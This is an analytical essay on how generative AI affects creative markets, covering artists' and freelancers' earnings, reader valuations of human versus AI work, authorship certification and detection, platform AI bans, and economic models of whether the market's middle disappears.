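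*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares American artists' earnings from 2017 to 2024 by their occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks a language model could do or help with. Makridis's article for the polling company Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives music directors and composers an exposure score of about 0.70, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did no worse than in the others, and by some measures slightly better, but employment grew more slowly in some of them in 2023.

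That is more reassuring about artists in general than about illustrators, because the scores measure exposure to language models, not image generators, and may miss much of what happened to people who draw for a living. Working hours in the exposed occupations also rose from 2022 and stayed up, while the small gain in earnings faded in 2024, so hourly pay may have fallen. An occupation's average can also hold steady while some of its members do much better and others much worse.

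*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for short contracts, until April 2023. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, freelancers in design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in other fields. Writers and editors had almost identical losses after ChatGPT came out. The average freelancer made only about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss is around $10 a month.

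Freelancers who had earned more in the past lost more jobs. Because many of the estimates were imprecise, the authors call this only "suggestive evidence" that the best freelancers suffered most. INFORMS, which published the study, left out that caution in its press release, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), and announced that top performers were hit hardest.

Newer data from Upwork show a similar pattern. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analysed 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they built a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win, and measured how much the prediction depended on the person's profile (skills, education, work history and reviews) and how much on the hourly rate. In the fields most exposed to AI, the profile's contribution fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT's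 release, and the hourly rate's contribution rose by about 1.1%. Over the last four quarters, the changes were larger, at 10.1% and 1.8%. Demand also shifted toward cheaper freelancers, and freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage.

This makes freelance work more of a commodity, but the shift is small so far. It is strongest in translation, which has the highest exposure score. Photography has almost the lowest, because the scores measure exposure to language models. Siddiq and Zhang saw only the rates freelancers were asking in March 2026, so they can't tell whether anyone had lowered their rates.

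Upwork's own findings are more positive. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork's finding that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work. According to Allwork.Space's *Skilled freelancing jumps 36 as AI rewards expertise over routine work* (2026), the company's latest index shows that freelancers who use AI earn 34% more an hour than those who don't. Upwork has an interest in saying so, and better-paid people may simply be quicker to take up AI. But its claim about simple work doesn't contradict the academic findings. AI can replace simple tasks and also hurt top-rated people, because a highly rated copy-editor still does a job that ChatGPT can do passably.

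*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) covers interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer said a logo used to take three to five days, and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. That saves a lot of time for a designer who still has customers, but those customers can also use AI to make logos themselves.

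None of this evidence shows the middle of the market losing most. On Upwork the gap between strong and ordinary profiles has narrowed, whereas a split market should widen it. The forecast could still be right if Upwork's top freelancers are in the middle of the profession, because then the middle is shrinking. The most successful illustrators probably don't look for work there, and Hui and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the site's top freelancers are also highly skilled by the standards of the wider population. To find out, researchers would need the incomes of illustrators from the best-known down to the part-timers, which none of these studies includes.

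Some of the pressure on middling earners may come from higher-skilled freelancers. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that after AI arrived, these freelancers bid for proportionally fewer contracts worth more than $1,000 and more of the cheaper ones. Someone who used to live on $400 jobs would then be competing with people who used to ignore such work.

### Did prices fall toward cost?

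Prices in these markets mostly did not fall to the cost of generating a picture. The stock-image site kept its single price, budgets on Mihuashi fell by perhaps half but stayed far above that cost, and the best freelancers on Upwork charged about as much per job as before. But people working without AI got fewer sales, jobs and bookmarks. Sellers who hold their price when a cheap substitute appears lose customers, which is probably part of why the top freelancers did badly.

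Many of those customers seem to have left altogether. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Demirci and colleagues in which job posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. Mediabistro, a website for media workers, reports data from the finance company Ramp showing that freelance marketplaces' share of business spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that used freelance marketplaces in 2022 had stopped by 2025.

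A business that generates its own pictures, like the dental practice that used to buy stock photographs, does pay close to what they cost to produce. But the few cents it pays aren't included in the average price on any of these sites. The studies count it as a lost sale at most, so they probably understate how far the price of an acceptable picture has fallen.

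## Why some content keeps a higher price

Customers on Mihuashi kept paying artists for pictures after the leaked model could draw similar ones for free. A premium tier consists of sales like these, and whether it lasts depends on why customers pay. They may want better work than AI can do, a person who will answer for mistakes, work by an artist they are attached to, or something only one seller can supply. Progress in AI threatens some of these reasons much more than others.

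### Four reasons to pay more

Human work can keep a higher price because it is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write short passages in the styles of famous authors, then had readers compare them without knowing which was which. When the AI had only instructions and examples, readers from top creative writing programmes chose the human passage about three times in four. A magazine with readers like these could keep charging for human stories, but a premium for quality lasts only while AI stays worse. When the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the same readers chose the AI passage slightly more often than the human one.

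Buyers also pay for accuracy and for someone to be liable for mistakes. A house buyer in Britain may pay a surveyor hundreds of pounds for a signed report, partly for the chance to sue if the surveyor carelessly misses rot. AI could become more accurate than surveyors, who would then lose the part of the premium they earn for accuracy. The guarantee would still be worth something, because its value depends on who bears the cost of a mistake. But an AI company could also offer a guarantee, so this premium won't necessarily go to people.

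Attachment to a known author or performer depends least on how good AI gets. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read identical metaphors credited either to a famous 20th-century poet or to a computer program. They found the metaphors more meaningful, and read more into them, when the poet was credited. Since the words were the same, better AI writing couldn't have closed the gap. This preference helps people who are already famous but does little for newcomers.

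Finally, content may keep a higher price because only one seller can supply it. Copyright gives a novel's owner the exclusive right to sell it, but SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that American copyright doesn't cover material a machine generates without sufficient human authorship. If a publisher bought a wholly AI-written thriller, any rival could reprint it, so the text would be worth little to the publisher however good it was. A seller can also be the only source for practical reasons, like the only photographer on a bridge when it collapses. Neither kind of exclusivity depends on AI staying worse, but both are valuable only if buyers want that particular work. Copyright doesn't cover style, and the AI passages that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested imitated famous authors without copying their sentences.

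### How good AI work is in late 2026

Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgments on passages of up to 450 words, in the styles of 50 authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The table shows how often readers thought the AI passage was better written. The percentages in the middle column were calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Chose AI working from instructions and examples | Chose AI trained on the author's complete works |
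|---|---|---|
| 28 with creative writing training | 27% | 58% |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 57% | 70% |

Training a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a novel. The $81 does not include the work of turning raw text into a book.

The human writers in the experiment were also imitating other authors, such as Han Kang, so it doesn't show that AI can beat those authors themselves. Short passages also can't show whether a plot holds together for 300 pages. But the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, so the results probably understate what AI can do.

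Ordinary readers are easier to please than trained ones. In *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read either a human-written or an AI-written story, and those who read the AI story rated theirs as better and more absorbing. The published version covers 1,682 adults and six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave ChatGPT and 100 students the same 100 prompts, and readers found ChatGPT's stories as novel and entertaining as the students' but less absorbing. Professional writers don't always do better against AI than students do. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by award-winning authors and some by AI, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the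 AI ones.

Nobody has run such a clean test on whole novels, but publishers' behaviour suggests that AI novels can pass for human ones. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost deals or had books pulled from shops after people accused them of using AI. There would be little dispute over such cases if AI novels were easy to spot.

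Most people can't reliably spot AI pictures either. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The typical reader got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were better than a beginner's first attempts, but they date from 2024 and image models have improved since.

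There is less evidence on sound and video. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing when they tried to tell AI images, audio and text from human ones. For video, the evidence is mostly commercial. AI studios are already budgeting for 100-minute films, so length is no longer the obstacle it was, but that doesn't show whether audiences would choose such a film over an ordinary one.

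### What a human label is worth

People tend to like a work less if they think AI made it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing* covers sixteen experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed it came from AI. Chen and colleagues list similar results for paintings, music and news headlines. In *Bot or not*, readers preferred the AI story to the human one, but they rated either story higher when told a person had written it. AI stories that readers believed a person had written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

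The penalty doesn't always appear. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a 200-word story with a human label, an AI label or no label. They found no reliable difference in how much people enjoyed the story or would recommend it. But people guessed that the story with the human label had taken about two and a half hours to write, far longer than the one with the AI label, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more.

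These are all ratings, which people can give without spending any money. The 72.9% of respondents in *Struggle Premium* (2026) who said they would pay more for human-made creative work didn't have to spend any either.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people would actually pay more for a story they believed a human had written. They had 654 Americans read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half the participants were told that AI wrote it, and the rest believed it was Brown's. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending. They drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid the price and read on. This rule gives people no reason to overstate or understate the most they would pay.

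The readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups each offered about 18 cents for the ending, with a difference of 0.2 cents. Both groups were also willing to spend nearly the same time copying out text to earn it. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made no difference to the offers.

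A small premium could still exist. In Abel and Johnson's data, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an offer 4.8 cents higher. A drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict an offer about 1.3 cents (7%) lower, too small a difference to detect reliably with 654 people. A large premium looks unlikely, at least for this kind of reader. But people were deciding halfway through a story, which is different from choosing a book in a shop. The experiment also tested the value of a human label, not of a favourite author, because a short biography can't turn someone into a fan.

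Pleasing prose may not earn much of a premium either. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, used the same method as Abel and Johnson and had 117 people rate the writing of four anonymous AI models and bid real money for access to them. Their tastes were consistent, but they didn't bid more for the writing they found more attractive. The sample was again small. Book sales, however, seem to favour human work. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI sold less, though that may be because they were worse books, not because readers knew how they were made.

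Outside experiments, people usually have to guess who made a work, and Chen and colleagues found that their preferences affect the guess. Those who had picked a picture as their favourite were 22 percentage points more likely than others to think a human had made it. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, at least a third picked an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. People willing to pay extra for human art could easily end up paying it for AI art.

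### When buyers can't tell the difference

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to describe what happens when sellers know how good their goods are and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones, which Americans call lemons, offer a price somewhere between what a good car and a lemon are worth. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

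Suppose travellers would pay $20 for a guide to Lisbon that a person researched there, and $4 for an AI-written one. If half the guides are AI-written and nobody can tell which, every guide sells for the average value, $12. A writer whose costs are $15 a copy loses $3 on each one and stops writing guides. In the table, 30 of the 50 human writers have costs of $15 and the other 20 have costs of $10.

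| Human guides | AI guides | Average price | Who gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $12.00 | The 30 writers with costs of $15 |
| 20 | 50 | $8.57 | The 20 writers with costs of $10 |
| 0 | 50 | $4.00 | Nobody, because the AI guides cost very little |

Travellers lose too, because they would have paid $20 for a guide that cost $15 to produce. If a share *s* of the guides is written by humans, the price is 4 + 16*s* dollars. Writers with costs of $15 can therefore stay in the market only while humans write at least 11 of every 16 guides, or about 69%.

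The market unravels like this only if buyers can't learn what they bought. A guide that lists closed restaurants soon gets bad reviews, so sellers can still charge more for quality that readers can judge. But a reader can finish a novel without learning whether a person wrote it, so a premium for human authorship is more vulnerable than a premium for good work. The unraveling also depends on a big gap between the two values, such as $20 versus $4, and Abel and Johnson found almost no gap.

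Copyright gives publishers a stronger reason than readers have to care who wrote a book. In July 2026, a debut crime novelist had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, worth a reported $2.4 million, after a fourteen-bidder auction. According to SmarterArticles, the novelist's agents then withdrew the manuscript because they could no longer substantiate what they had been told about AI use. The novelist says the work is entirely his own, and offers dated drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages as evidence.

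Something similar happened with *Wild Horse Country*. Its author denies using AI and, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. In a letter that Schmidt reprints, the author's agent mentions eleven drafts and a notebook of plans but still refers to a "significant question-mark" over the book. These buyers withdrew, whereas Akerlof's would have offered a lower average price.

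### Labels, certificates and metadata

Human makers could escape the lemons problem by proving who they are. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between good and bad AI systems rather than between pieces of content. Full information about the systems solved the problem, and a simple badge helped if it reliably flagged the bad ones.

Sellers of AI work also want certificates of human authorship. Suppose a certificate adds $2 to the cost of each Lisbon guide. A writer whose other costs are $15 could sell at $20 and keep $3. But an AI publisher who gets the certificate dishonestly could sell a $4 guide for $20. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to be at least $124 per copy to remove the expected profit from cheating.

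Existing certificates rely heavily on writers' honesty. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses a "Human Authored" mark to writers who declare that they wrote the text themselves. Amazon requires people who publish on Kindle to report AI-generated content. The novelist Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

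*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* shows why following such advice can be profitable. In its main example, a platform's detector is right 60% of the time, and viewers who discover hidden AI use value the work 20% less than if the creator had disclosed it. Suppose an AI video is as good as a human one, but viewers value it at half as much once they see the label. A creator who discloses AI use earns 50% of what a human video would earn. One who hides it has a 40% chance of earning the full amount and a 60% chance of earning only 40%, which averages 64%. For disclosure to earn as much as hiding, the platform must penalize creators it catches by about 23% of a human video's earnings.

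A platform may not want to set that penalty. In the model, requiring disclosure raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate, and it always lowers creators' total profit. Once AI is good enough, the platform's best penalty is zero, and nobody makes human work any more. Better detectors don't change this, because by then they only reduce the earnings of popular AI videos. The model also assumes that human creators who are wrongly flagged can appeal for free, which may not have been true for *Wild Horse Country*.

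But detectors are getting better. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the leading AI models now match Pangram, a specialist detector. Given text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company 98% of the time. They were less accurate on text from models that anyone can download. Training a model on a particular author's books can also make its text harder to detect. When Chakrabarty and colleagues did this, the version of Pangram available in 2025 caught only 3% of the passages.

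The leading models can sometimes name the human author too. One model identified who wrote 92% of the stories by the best-known writers, but under 2% of those by writers it reported not knowing. A famous novelist's style therefore works a little like a signature, but debut novelists, who most need proof of authorship, have no earlier work to compare a manuscript with.

Provenance metadata records how someone made a file. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies support, attaches a signed history to a photo or video, showing what device or program produced it and what edits followed. But a screenshot doesn't keep this history, and most files never had one, so a missing history doesn't show how a file was made.

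Even when metadata survives, it may not show buyers how AI was used, because using AI to fix a comma can leave the same trace as using it to invent a chapter. The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the author of a prize-winning novel after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of some files. The author denies using AI. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), Boréal couldn't establish how AI had been used and said there might never be a definitive answer.

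### Sites that keep AI out

A platform can also ban AI work so that buyers don't have to judge each item. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI artwork.

The researchers attribute most of this to what artists inferred from the policies about the platforms' plans, and less to the tool or the enforcement of the ban. Artists worried about being replaced by AI, low quality and copyright. On Lofter, popular artists and those who also posted elsewhere cut back most. Akerlof's model also predicts that the best sellers leave first, but here they left before any collapse in price, because of where they thought the platform was going. Artists on the stock-image site also cut their uploads after its announcement,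 before AI images arrived.

A ban on AI work can evidently keep good artists on a site. The Chinese evidence covers only the artists, so it doesn't show whether customers will pay more there. It also doesn't show how a small human-only site would keep AI work out once its prices were high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

When ChatGPT came out, about 1.6% of articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish stock analysis, showed signs of AI. That figure rose to 13.5%, then dropped steeply after the site banned AI use as plagiarism in 2023. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes research on about 76,000 of the site's articles. Authors who took up AI published 33.1% more than those who didn't, but their AI articles drew fewer comments, and editors picked fewer of them. Trading in a stock rose by 15.6% in the ten minutes after a human article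 about it, and by 8.0% after an AI one.

Investors seem to have noticed the difference without any label, which counts against the lemons argument. AI-assisted articles also moved the market more when the writer had been on the site for at least 18 months than when the writer had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. Experienced contributors may have had more to say, or readers may have trusted their track records. Either would let a known analyst charge more while still using AI.

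The researchers used detectors to identify the AI articles, so some of the fall after the ban may have come from authors learning to hide their use of AI. But if the ban worked, readers also lost some benefits of AI use. At the peak of that use, analysts covered about 47% of firms, up from roughly 40%, and many of the additions were small companies that nobody had been writing about. Trading in shares became 5% to 6% more liquid, meaning investors could buy and sell more easily, so even an ordinary article about a neglected company was apparently better than none.

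Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* that the opinions in Seeking Alpha's AI-assisted posts helped to predict later returns, and that AI use was associated with a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and preceded higher volatility. Knowing which of the two sites a post was on would therefore have been more useful to a reader than knowing that it was AI-assisted.

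## What "the middle" means and when it disappears

The middle of the content market can mean its works, offers, publishers or creators, and a forecast about one of these can come true while a forecast about another fails. The middle can also shrink for reasons unrelated to a split into cheap and premium ends.

### Four middles

| Middle | What it consists of | Example | What would show it emptying |
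|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Works | A competent but unremarkable guide to Lisbon | Fewer new works that readers rate as middling when they don't know who made them |
| Price | Offers | A magazine subscription at $8 a month | Fewer sales between the cheapest and the dearest offers |
| Publisher | Firms | A regional newspaper with 80 staff | Fewer mid-sized firms, with a smaller share of all revenue |
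| Earnings | Creators | An illustrator who makes $40,000 a year | Fewer people with middling incomes, counting those who gave up |

These middles can move in opposite directions. Suppose three mid-sized publishers each sell a cooking magazine for $8 a month, and a large publisher buys all three, keeps the magazines running and launches two more at the same price. The publisher middle loses three firms, while the price middle grows from three magazines to five. If the new owner also replaces the salaried recipe writers with cheaper freelancers, the earnings middle shrinks too. Readers may not notice any of these changes.

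Doug Shapiro's evidence for a barbell, like Fang's, is about firms. Besides retail, Shapiro points to health care, where giant insurers and private "concierge" doctors prosper while mid-sized hospitals struggle, and to education, where small regional colleges are failing in competition with online courses and elite universities. He explains this partly with the business theorist Michael Porter's 1980 argument that a firm can beat its rivals only by having lower costs or offering something different. He also blames lax antitrust enforcement and the internet, which makes big firms bigger and lets customers compare prices. These causes all predate generative AI. They also don't explain what happens to works of middling quality, since a giant publisher could produce thousands of them.

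The book *Dream machine* (2026) argues that the premium for human work goes mostly to famous artists and to creators who serve a particular place, culture or niche. It argues that mid-career professionals who do competent, typical work get little of that premium and are the most exposed to AI. This is plausible, but it is one writer's reading of data from 2025 and 2026, and the studies of illustrators and freelancers don't show the middle losing most.

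"The middle" can also refer to article length. In *Embrace the barbell*, Tran urges news organisations to drop medium-length stories and publish either very short or very long ones. This advice is about format, so a publisher of any size could follow it, whatever it charges.

### Telling a barbell from other markets

Middle-income creators can lose money in at least four kinds of market. The table shows how $100 million in sales might change in a made-up market of 1,000 creators, sorted by income.

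| Market | Top 10 creators | Next 90 | Other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $40m | $40m | $20m | $100m |
| Barbell | $50m | $15m | $35m | $100m |
| Superstar market | $70m | $20m | $10m | $100m |
| Long tail | $25m | $30m | $45m | $100m |
| General decline | $20m | $20m | $10m | $50m |

The next 90 creators lose money in every case, so we can't tell from their complaints which market we are in. Both ends gain only in the barbell. To recognise it, researchers need everyone's income, including that of people at the bottom, and the total for the whole market. People who say the middle is disappearing often have figures only for the top and the middle.

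In a superstar market, which the economist Sherwin Rosen described in 1981, a small difference in talent produces a huge difference in income. When copies cost almost nothing, the best performer can serve the whole audience, and few people will choose a slightly worse recording at the same price. This can happen without any premium prices, since a hit song and an obscure one cost a Spotify subscriber the same. Testing whether the middle of the price range is disappearing therefore requires sales data sorted by price instead of by popularity.

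Anderson argued the opposite in *The Long Tail*, that the future of entertainment lay in millions of niche markets, because an online shop can stock far more than a physical one. He expected audiences to drift away from hits once they could find things closer to their own tastes.

Elberse (2008), in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, tested the long-tail theory on home video sales from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles that sold only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number that sold none quadrupled. At the top, sales became concentrated in fewer titles. A professor interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton also found that film rentals became more concentrated at the top over roughly the same years. Marginal Revolution's *Has "The Long Tail" been refuted?* (2008) objected that Elberse had used too strict a test, because niches can become more important without earning more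 than the hits.

Elberse's figures also show how much business can come from works that are neither hits nor obscure. On Rhapsody, an early music subscription service, the top 1% of tracks had 32% of plays and the top 10% had 78%. The tracks in between, roughly the 10,000th to the 100,000th most popular, therefore had 46%. Rhapsody was a superstar market by most standards, but these tracks, which few radio stations would have had room for, had more plays than either the tracks above them or the tracks below.

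### Vanishing middles before AI

Authors have worried for decades about the "midlist", the books that publishers don't expect to be bestsellers. The Authors Guild commissioned a reporter to study the problem. The resulting *Report to the Authors Guild Midlist Books Study Committee* (Kirkpatrick, 2000) counted mainly literary fiction and serious nonfiction as midlist, and found that publishers were producing as many such books as ever. Across all subjects, the number of new hardcovers and trade paperbacks rose by about a third between 1986 and 1996.

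The midlist's share of sales fell. The top 30 bestsellers sold about 17 million copies in 1986 and 31 million in 1996. Kirkpatrick says their share of adult hardcover sales rose from 7% to 13%, though the earlier figure is about 9% when calculated from the totals in the report. Kirkpatrick mainly blames chain bookshops. A place on a front table in a chain's shops could cost a publisher $10,000, while the whole marketing budget for a midlist book was usually under $5,000.

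Kirkpatrick concludes that midlist sales also fell in absolute terms, but this is harder to confirm because the same figures show adult hardcover sales outside the 30 bestsellers rising from about 167 million to 204 million. Those totals include older books and cookbooks, so sales of literary novels may still have fallen.

Two decades later, the figures looked worse. According to Publishers Weekly's *Is Publishing Too Top-Heavy?* (2019), print sales of the 100 bestselling adult titles rose nearly 30% in about two years, while sales of titles ranked from 101 to 10,000 fell 16%. Sales of lower-ranked titles were flat. The president of one publishing house said there were now super-bestsellers, bestsellers and everything else.

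That is probably the best evidence of a shrinking middle from before generative AI, but it looks more like a superstar market than a barbell, because the bottom gained nothing. The period was also short, and political books did unusually well in 2018. Ranks 101 to 10,000 include everything from near-bestsellers to books that most shops don't stock, so the 16% could hide large differences within that group.

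There were similar fears in Hollywood, where the actor Matt Damon told a newspaper that nobody made dramas with budgets of $15 million to $60 million any more. Follows's *Has the mid-budget drama disappeared?* checked this against films released in American cinemas from 1997 to 2016 and found that studios were still making them, such as *Hidden Figures* (2016), which cost $25 million. But the average drama's budget, adjusted for inflation, fell from $36.5 million in 1997 to $21.3 million in 2013, then rose to $30.6 million in 2016.

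Follows could find budgets for only 55% of the films, and an increase in cheap dramas would lower the average budget even if no mid-budget film disappeared. Damon also said that many dramas were moving to television. If so, a count of cinema releases would show a loss when the work had only moved. Someone counting human-made articles on news sites could make the same mistake if the writers had moved to newsletters.

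The middle grew among musicians on Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) compares royalties in 2017 and 2025.

| Royalties from Spotify in the year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
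| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 |

In both years, about 2% of the artists who generated more than $10,000 in royalties also generated more than $1 million. The middle of the distribution therefore kept its shape as royalties rose at every level, and only the very top grew faster than the rest. These royalties are counted before record labels, publishers and distributors take their cut, so they don't measure what musicians take home. Inflation also pushed some artists over the thresholds. Still, a fast-growing market evidently raised royalties for middling earners as well as stars.

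### Why AI could open a gap

None of these earlier cases had a cheap end that was improving quickly. A simple example shows why that matters for the quality middle.

Quality runs from 0 to 100, and all buyers rank works in the same order. The buyer who values quality most will pay $0.50 per point, or $50 for a perfect work. A human work costs its maker $10 per sale, including a share of the cost of making the first copy. Without AI, a human work can cover its cost only if its quality is at least 20, because even the buyer who values quality most will pay only $10 for 20 points.

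Then AI work of quality 60 becomes available for free. Even the keenest buyer will now pay only for the points above 60. A human work of quality 70 offers ten extra points, so it can sell for at most $5, and its maker loses at least $5 on every sale. At quality 80 it can sell for $10, and the maker just breaks even. So nobody makes anything with a quality between 60 and 80.

In general, human work has to beat the AI by its own cost divided by the most any buyer will pay per point. Here that is $10 ÷ $0.50, or 20 points, which is the width of the gap.

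| Situation | AI quality | Human cost per sale | Human work pays from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | $10 | 20 | No gap |
| Free AI | 60 | $10 | 80 | Gap from 60 to 80 |
| Better free AI | 85 | $10 | 105 | No premium tier |
| Free AI, and AI tools for human creators | 60 | $2 | 64 | Gap from 60 to 64 |

The market therefore splits into cheap and premium ends only if AI's work stays well below the quality of the best human work and human work stays expensive. If AI gets too good, the premium end disappears along with the middle, and if human work gets cheap enough, the middle comes back.

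In the example, the best works stay on the market, but the highest prices disappear. Before AI, a perfect work could sell for $50. Now the most eager buyer will pay only $20, the value of its 40 extra points, and all the surviving human works sell for $20 or less, which used to be a low price for human work.

A work's audience also matters, because a larger one spreads the first-copy cost over more sales. A work that costs $10,000 to make costs $10 a sale with 1,000 buyers and $1 a sale with 10,000. At $1, it needs a quality of only 62 to survive, or 64 if the extra buyers would pay just $0.25 a point. Popular works of middling quality can therefore survive in the gap where equally good works with small audiences can't. On this reasoning, AI would hurt a competent guide to a small town before it hurt a competent guide to Paris.

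The gap also narrows if the AI isn't free. If AI work of quality 60 cost the buyer $4, human work would be worth buying at quality 72 or above, instead of 80 or above.

### When buyers disagree about quality

The gap depends on buyers all ranking works in the same order, which they often don't. A birdwatching magazine might score 65 with the general public and 90 with birdwatchers. If enough birdwatchers subscribe, it does well even though its score with the general public falls in the range the example leaves empty. The quality middle is therefore most at risk where buyers largely agree on which works are better, as with product photographs or summaries of company results.

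AI might push producers further into such niches. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, Liu and Zhu (2026) model producers who can publish only a limited amount of information. A producer covering a new plant-based food could report on its nutrition and safety, which nearly everyone cares about, or on its environmental record, which matters more to some people than to others.

In the model, what producers do depends on how reliable the AI is. An unreliable AI changes nothing. A somewhat better one forces them to cut prices, though nobody switches to it yet. Once AI is reliable enough, the people least interested in a producer's speciality switch to it. The producer then has less reason to cover the basics and puts more effort into the speciality. In one version, the AI learns from what producers publish, so they also cut back on the basics to make it a weaker competitor.

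In Liu and Zhu's theory, general-interest information disappears. This is not one of the four middles, since a specialist publication can be mid-sized, charge a moderate price and pay its writers moderate salaries. The effect is weaker where many producers compete. Liu and Zhu relied on theory because the market is too new to measure these effects fully, so we don't yet know whether publishers behave this way.

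### Whether human creators with AI refill the middle

The most direct objection to the forecast is that human creators can also use AI. In the example, if AI tools cut the cost of a human work from $10 to $2, the gap shrinks from 20 points to four. An illustrator who used to spend two days on a book cover might spend three hours, and could then afford to sell covers only slightly better than what the customer could generate alone.

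But even when mid-quality work returns to the market, its creators' income may not. Before AI, a work of quality 70 could sell for $35 and cost $10, for a profit of $25. Now it sells for at most $5 and costs $2, for a profit of at most $3. The creator needs more than eight times as many sales to make the same profit.

Even the $3 price holds only if few others can produce the same thing. If anyone with the same tools can reach quality 70, competition will push the price toward $2. The creator needs some skill the tools don't supply, such as knowing the subject or spotting the AI's mistakes. On Seeking Alpha, AI-assisted articles by experienced contributors moved share prices more than those by newcomers, which suggests such skills can still matter. If AI alone reached quality 70, customers would have no reason to pay for the assisted version.

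Formal models often leave out people who use AI as a creative assistant. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) puts them in a separate category and excludes them from its main model, which assumes that generating AI content takes no effort and gives the creator little control over the result. This simplifies the mathematics, but a model with only handmade and effortless content can't show the middle refilling with work that is partly handmade and partly AI-generated.

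### A model that predicts a barbell

In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), creators also choose between human work and AI. The model explicitly predicts a barbell, with a "middle-class hollow".

Each buyer has a taste for quality, θ. The benefit of buying a work is θ times its quality, minus its price, minus a penalty for "information pollution", the trouble of finding good work among AI content. The penalty is β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of AI content, β is how much the clutter bothers people and η is a scaling factor. The penalty rises with D, but more and more slowly. People who would gain nothing from any of the works buy none.

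A human work of quality q costs ½γq² to make, where γ sets how expensive human effort is. Doubling the quality therefore quadruples the cost. An AI work costs a small fixed amount, κ, plus a little for each unit of quality, but AI can't produce work above a certain maximum quality.

In the paper's settings, the AI ceiling is 0.65 of human quality, κ is 0.10 and AI costs 0.05 per unit of quality, so an AI work at the ceiling costs about 0.13. If the best human work costs 1.00, a human work at the same quality costs about 0.42. The cost therefore more than triples just above the ceiling, for a work that is hardly better. Creators stay at the ceiling or go well past it, leaving the space just above it empty, for the same reason as in the example with free AI.

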